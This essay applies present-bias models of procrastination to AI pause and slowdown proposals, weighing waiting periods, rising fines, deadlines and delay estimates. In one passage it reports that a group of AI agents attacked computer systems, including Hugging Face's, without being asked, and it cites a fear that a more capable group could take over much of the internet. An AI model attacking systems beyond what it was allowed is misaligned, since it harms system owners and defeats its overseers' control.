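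Present bias would push a government towards taking the resources from capability research in both cases, because customers would feel that loss only later. This bias could therefore lead a government to slow AI development, the opposite of what the argument predicts, even when taking the resources from customers now would do less harm.

### When the benefits arrive

The benefits of a pause more plausibly come later. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A pause at the start immediately removes the danger of training stronger models, but that danger is tiny at first. The main benefit is that researchers understand safety better by the time dangerous models arrive.

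That might be only a year or two away, much sooner than the benefits of most climate policies. But β reduces all future benefits by the same proportion, so an official who overweights the present could neglect both.

### Who is supposed to be procrastinating

Nobody appears to have measured the present bias (β) of the people who would decide on an AI pause. The experiments mostly tested students and paid workers doing dull tasks. A group may also delay because its members disagree, rather than because they are present-biased.

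It is also unclear who would decide. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory, should determine the pace of AI. If a company is waiting for a law while legislators are waiting for a treaty, each may be reluctant to go first even though none of them gives too much weight to the present.

The argument also requires these people to expect that they will pause later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, predicts that the United States will soon try to control the speed of AI development, as capabilities grow and harmful incidents continue. But he thinks a pause would be a blunder, and his forecast that the government will act does not show that the government plans to.

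Amodei does not plan to pause AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a condition, not a date he could put off, so he isn't procrastinating on a pause, though he may be wrong to reject one.

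The argument therefore applies better to a slowdown than to a complete pause. Many people in the industry now say they want a slowdown and expect to do more about it later. A legislature can also act on that expectation even when few of its members share it.

### When the danger keeps growing

The householder puts off the drain forever because another year without it always costs the same. If AI becomes more dangerous every year, the risk of delaying a pause for another year will eventually stop seeming small.

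As an illustration, suppose a precaution costs 100, all of it immediately, and would permanently remove the danger. Waiting from year 0 to year 1 costs 2, and the cost of waiting another year then rises by 50 percent annually:

| Year | Cost of waiting another year | Time-consistent agent | Sophisticated agent | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 1 | 3.0 | Waits | Waits | Waits |
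| 2 | 4.5 | Acts | Acts | Waits |
| 3 | 6.8 | – | – | Waits |
| 4 | 10.1 | – | – | Waits |
| 5 | 15.2 | – | – | Acts |

The time-consistent agent acts in year 2, when the cost of another year's delay first exceeds about 3.1, the amount it saves by putting off the cost of acting for a year. The naive agent also plans at the start to act in year 2, but when that year comes it prefers to wait until year 3. It keeps waiting until the cost of another year's delay exceeds 14.5, and acts in year 5.

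The sophisticated agent knows that if it waits in year 2, it will not act until year 5. In year 2, acting immediately costs 100, while waiting three years seems to cost 100.1, counting both the precaution and the growing danger. So it acts in year 2, but with a β of 0.897 instead of 0.9, it would wait until year 5. Foresight prevents endless delay, but when the danger is growing, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act much sooner than a naive one.

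On the long-run view, the naive agent loses only about 11 by delaying three years, but a danger with an average loss of 2 can be a small chance of losing far more. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as taking the precaution, a loss of 1,000, the agent runs about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe over the three extra years. It would usually act in year 5 having lost little, but occasionally the catastrophe would come first.

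The naive agent's delay depends mainly on how quickly the danger of waiting grows. If the danger doubles every year, the time-consistent agent acts in year 1 and the naive agent in year 3. If it grows by 10 percent a year, the time-consistent agent acts in year 5 and the naive agent in year 21.

The delay is also shorter if much of the cost comes later. When only a quarter of the cost is immediate, the naive agent in the table acts in year 3, one year late. If the main cost of a pause is lost future growth, present bias of this strength would probably delay it moderately rather than indefinitely.

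A moderate delay could still be disastrous if AI improves very fast. In Gan's scenario, a government that broke its plan just once, putting off a pause for one year, would lose two thirds of the 18 months in which a pause could help. By Gan's formula, the chance of catastrophe during that year is about 15 percent.

### From a six-month pause to a two-week wait

The proposals made between 2023 and 2026 show how closely real decisions resemble the model. In 2023, as Gan notes, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories kept training stronger models.

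Amodei (2026) later defended that choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compared studying their safety to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a good reason to wait, and it would stop applying once models became more capable. But he gave this account three years later, and people who have put something off often find good reasons afterwards.

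On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a more cautious request, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The letter lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

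A naive agent might do the same, making an easy preparation now and leaving the sacrifice for later. A more sensible explanation for the letter is that a slowdown is hard to enforce without ways to check what companies and countries are doing, so developing those tools could make it less burdensome and more likely to succeed. A week after the letter, forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could make American companies slow down immediately with almost no preparation, although preparation would help. If they are right, the employees had good reason to want the tools, but the government does not have to wait for them.

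In a September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

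Someone who believes this should not think another year's delay would do little harm. Yet the only immediate step Amodei committed Anthropic to was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He left limits on the speed of development to agreements between companies and between governments.

Other leaders responded warmly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had already delayed the launch of a model called Astra the week before to strengthen its safeguards. That was a real sacrifice, though a company can keep developing a stronger model while it delays a launch.

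In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first. He said Anthropic would wait 14 days for the time being, and would also delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Under this proposal, the United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely could.

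Lifland also estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay two milestones, full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These median estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement. Lifland thinks the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company's other research would continue. In his view, making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years.

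### What else could explain the delay

The gap between 14 days now and 60 to 90 days later looks like present bias, in which a naive person makes a small sacrifice today and plans a larger one for the future. But a company that fears its competitors would make the same choice, because a voluntary wait holds back only the company that adopts it, while a law would hold all of them back. The July letter gives this explanation for the whole industry, saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

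Countries could also keep racing without any present bias. In Gan's model of pause agreements, two countries could both gain from a pause, but racing is still the best choice for each if it expects the other to race. A country can even have a safety reason not to slow down alone. When Gan assumes that the country in second place keeps racing, two of the domestic rules studied lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. One of these rules makes companies use older models for AI research, much as Amodei's waiting period would. The overall chance rises because the rival can catch up while both countries have dangerous AI, which creates two possible sources of catastrophe.

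Companies may also have a lot of money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A company that expects large profits from developing AI quickly might favor mild rules over a pause even if its managers weigh the present and the future correctly.

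Governments can also be slow for reasons unrelated to what they want. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A legislature that wants to act this year may still take two years to pass a law, whereas the householder could call a builder at any time.

The record also lacks a series of missed dates, which would be the clearest sign of procrastination. The companies that ignored the 2023 letter did not promise to pause in 2024 and then change their plans. The people who most want a pause, such as those at the AI Futures Project, cannot impose one, and Amodei, who could stop one leading company, thinks a pause would be a mistake. This looks more like disagreement than a group repeatedly failing to do what it intends.

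Both a time-consistent agent and a naive one act when the danger becomes large enough, but the naive one acts later. AI leaders have recently changed their minds, but unless we know how harmful they thought another year's delay was, we can't tell from the date of their proposals whether they acted at the right time or waited too long.

Their reactions to a pause that begins in the future would be more informative. A present-biased government should readily support a pause that starts in two years, then try to postpone it as the date approaches, even if nothing else has changed. An opponent of pausing should object as soon as it is proposed. A government that mainly fears its rivals should support a pause that also binds them, and should still support it when it begins, as long as the rivals keep to the agreement.

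## Deadlines, penalties and cheaper first steps

In the model, changing when the costs fall can be enough to get a present-biased government to act, without making it more patient. The householder with the storm drain prefers waiting a year to building now by only about 4 units. A fine of 5, due next year if they don't build now, would end the delay, because the householder counts it as 4.4 today. A small discount that expires this year would do the same. So would a contract signed now for work that starts next year, if the householder couldn't put the work off again.

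### Fines that rise with delay

The right fine for the drain is easy to find because the cost of the task never changes. But most tasks are easier at some times than others, and a good scheme lets people wait for an easier time. O'Donoghue and Rabin study this problem in *Incentives for Procrastinators* (1999). In their model, each period of delay harms an employer or regulator, and the cost to the person doing the task varies at random.

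If the regulator knows how the cost of the task varies, it can always design incentives that produce the best timing. Often, though, only the person doing the task knows this. The regulator can still get the best timing from time-consistent people by charging them for the harm their delay causes. With procrastinators it often can't, and the best available scheme usually penalizes delay more heavily as time passes.

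A simplified example without the randomness shows why. Two naive firms, each with a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1, must file a safety report, and each week that either firm delays harms the public by 2 units. The report costs the first firm 100 in any week, so that firm should file at once. It costs the second firm 10 this week, while its engineer is away, but only 2 from next week on, so that firm should wait a week. The regulator can't tell which firm is which, and fines for a week's delay are due the following week.

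| Fine per week of delay | First firm | Second firm | Waste compared with the best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never files | Files in week 2 | 2 a week, without end |
| 12 | Files at once | Files at once | 6 |
| 2 for the first week, then 12 | Files in week 2 | Files in week 2 | 2 |

A fine of 2 equals the harm, and time-consistent firms would respond to it correctly. The naive first firm compares a cost of 100 now with 0.9 × 102 = 91.8 next week, so it waits every week. Only a fine above about 11.1 would make it file at once, but any fine above about 9.1 makes the second firm rush. The rising fine gives the second firm the week it needs. The first firm wastes that week and then files, because waiting again would seem to cost 0.9 × 112 = 100.8, which is more than the 100 it would cost to file now.

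The scheme works here because the second firm's good reason for waiting lasts only a week. If its engineer were away for a year, the firm would face the heavy fine even though waiting was sensible.

### What deadlines did in experiments

A deadline is an extreme form of rising penalty for delay, with none before a certain date and a large one afterwards. The best-known evidence for deadlines comes from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one study, executive students wrote papers for a course, and in another, students proofread three texts for pay. In both studies, some students had evenly spaced deadlines and others chose their own. A third group in the proofreading study had only a final deadline. Students were penalised for each day they were late.

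Most participants who could set their own early deadlines did so, although a time-consistent person gains nothing by risking a penalty. The proofreaders did best with evenly spaced deadlines, less well with deadlines they chose and worst with only a final deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate but only partly correct for it when they set their own deadlines.

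That result now looks doubtful. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study and found that deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. The evidence from the course papers was already weak, because when Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the original data, the gain was significant only for final course grades and not for the tasks that had the deadlines.

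Bisin and Hyndman's word-sorting experiment also tested deadlines. In it, 197 students could sort up to three lists for $15 each. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some could set their own binding deadlines, and the rest had only the final deadline. Students who missed a deadline could not earn the $15 for that list.

| Deadlines for the three lists | Share of lists completed |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, set by the researchers | 40.6% |
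| Chosen by the student | 36.8% |
| Final date only | 47.0% |

Only the difference between the last two rows is statistically significant. Of the students who had the choice, between a third and just over 60 percent set an early deadline for the first list, depending on the session. The students who spaced out all three deadlines completed only about a quarter of their lists.

The deadlines seem to have hurt because students left too little time to correct mistakes. The software reported that a list contained an error but not where it was. Students who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing, compared with at least 70 percent for those who started a week or more ahead. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never tried the second. Yet at the start, students estimated their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 percent.

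When students had a single list to do in one week, 57 percent of those who could set a deadline finished, against 46 percent of those who couldn't. This is closer to the storm drain example, but with only 81 students, the difference could easily be chance. Bisin and Hyndman also describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham in which students had to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Weekly targets didn't lead more of them to finish.

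These experiments compare one deadline with several. Every group had a final date, so they don't test whether a deadline stops endless delay. They give good reason to doubt that a government would benefit from dividing a pause into many self-imposed stages, particularly if missing one stage ended the whole effort.

### A discount that expires

The evidence for making the first step cheaper is more encouraging. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) studied farmers in western Kenya, many of whom didn't use fertilizer even though it appeared profitable. Farmers have money just after the harvest but don't need fertilizer until the next season. A farmer who puts off the trip to buy it may have spent the money by then.

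Some farmers received a visit soon after the harvest and had a short time to accept an offer of fertilizer at full price with free delivery. The offer raised the number of farmers using fertilizer by around half or more, at least as much as a 50 percent subsidy offered later, when farmers needed the fertilizer.

The same is true of the storm drain. A small discount gets it built if the full price will return next year, but a permanent discount has to be much larger to work. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson also estimate that small, time-limited discounts could leave farmers better off than heavy subsidies, which can encourage them to use too much fertilizer.

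Present bias may be only part of the explanation. The visit also reached farmers when they had cash, and it may have reminded some who would otherwise have forgotten. But a time-consistent farmer who wanted fertilizer would have had a strong reason to save for it, so a shortage of cash later in the year doesn't fully explain why such a small offer worked.

For an AI pause, the equivalent would be help with whatever makes the first step unpleasant. A government could offer to pay for outside testing only at companies that adopt a slowdown this year. If the main obstacle is a minister's fight with the industry, the help has to make that fight easier, and a subsidy for a later stage of the pause would do little.

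The first step is also easier to take when it has an immediate benefit, which β doesn't reduce. Anthropic has delayed the main stage of training its next model, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Managers could see that gain within weeks, but they may never be able to identify a catastrophe that the delay prevented.

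### Agreeing to a cost that starts next year

Suppose a builder offers the householder a contract today for a drain next year. The cost and all the benefits are then in the future, so β reduces them by the same proportion and doesn't change whether the drain seems worthwhile. With savings worth 323 and a cost of 100 when the drain is built, the contract is worth 0.9 × 0.97 × (323 − 100) = 195 to the householder today. The householder signs, and would sign for any drain that saved more than about 3.1 a year, just as a time-consistent person would.

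When next year comes, the cost is immediate again, and postponing looks slightly better than building. If a householder can change the date for free, having signed in advance doesn't alter the choice they face when the builder arrives. They will postpone, sign for the following year just as gladly, and never get the drain.

If the householder puts down a deposit of 5 and loses it by postponing, the value of postponing falls from 195 to 190. Building is worth 191, so they build the drain. A naive householder has no objection to the deposit because they are sure they won't lose it. But the deposit has to be large enough. The patients in rural India who missed their appointments had also put down money in advance, and the penalty didn't get them to go.

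Another solution is to make the agreed action happen unless someone stops it. Bisin and Hyndman cite Thaler and Benartzi's work on a pension plan that raised savings. Workers agreed to save part of their future pay rises, and the deductions then began automatically. They could leave the plan, but leaving took effort.

A pause could begin in the same way. Legislators could pass a law this year that limits the training of stronger AI models starting in two years. They would probably find it easier to support than a limit that starts immediately. Delay would then favour the pause, because the limit would take effect unless legislators voted to repeal it. But nobody can fine a legislature for changing its mind, and companies would have two years to lobby for a repeal. How hard a pause is to reverse also depends on whether it is set by a law, an agency or a treaty.

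### A waiting period for new AI models

Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The initial burden would be small and would not begin immediately. As Lifland quotes the proposal, a qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as making chips calculate more efficiently, from AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement.

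The rule itself would not stop a company from selling the new model, and a company that accepts the rule today gives up nothing until it has trained such a model, so the industry should find it fairly easy to accept in advance. Following the rule would be harder once a company had finished a model that could speed up its research and a rival was close behind, because the sacrifice involved in waiting would then be immediate rather than a year away.

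Anthropic's version is a 14-day wait during which, according to Parekh, safety and security staff can still use the new model. Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can carry on during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This makes the wait easy to bear, but it also means the wait does little to slow progress. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two,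 but Gould and Bostock think his current proposals would not.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei proposes slowing to about 85 when the driver should stop. He supposes that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days.

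These criticisms are fair if the wait stays as short as it is, so the crucial question is whether anyone will lengthen it. Lifland sees some value in practising even a 14-day version, and a company that has learned to keep its researchers away from a new model for two weeks can probably manage two months more easily than one that hasn't.

As proposed, the agency would have to choose to lengthen the wait. Each increase would anger the industry immediately but improve safety only later, so officials could put it off as easily as legislators could put off the original law. The law could instead set the increases in advance, for example from 60 days to 90 after a year and 120 after two, and let the agency cancel one only if it published its reasons. Companies would then be agreeing to longer waits that start later, and the wait would grow if officials did nothing.

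A government could also apply a rising penalty directly, for example by charging companies a fee for training stronger models and raising it every three months until they accept a slowdown that outsiders can check. Delay already becomes more harmful as AI grows more dangerous, but most of that harm falls on other people, so a company has less reason to respond to it than to a fee.

### When the date is wrong

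A deadline prevents good delays as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, a time-consistent person has a job whose daily cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. With five days to do it, they can wait for an easy day, and the average cost is about 2.2. A two-day deadline raises the average to 3.75. Because this person has no present bias to correct, the earlier deadline only makes them worse off.

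A wrong date for an AI pause could do far more damage. In one of Gan's scenarios, a year-long pause had to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 of an 18-month rise in AI capability. Suppose a government chose month 14, and AI then advanced 50% faster than expected. The rise would take only 12 months, and the pause would begin two months after it ended. If AI advanced more slowly than expected, the pause would come before researchers had learned enough to protect the final models.

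Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because it starts when a company finishes a model, whatever the date. But someone must decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could improve its AI in many small steps and argue that none was large enough to count.

Anthropic has delayed training and plans to resume in January, but says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. This condition protects against resuming too soon, although Anthropic wants to resume and also judges its own progress. A government could use a date and a condition to start a pause rather than end one. The pause would begin on a fixed date or when models pass an agreed test of dangerous capabilities, whichever comes first.

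A law that sets a start date would still need a way to correct a date that turned out to be badly wrong, and a procrastinating government could use the same procedure to escape a good one. O'Donoghue and Rabin's result suggests a compromise that makes a first short postponement easy and later ones harder. The law might let a minister postpone the start once, by three months and with published reasons, and require a new vote of the legislature for any further delay.
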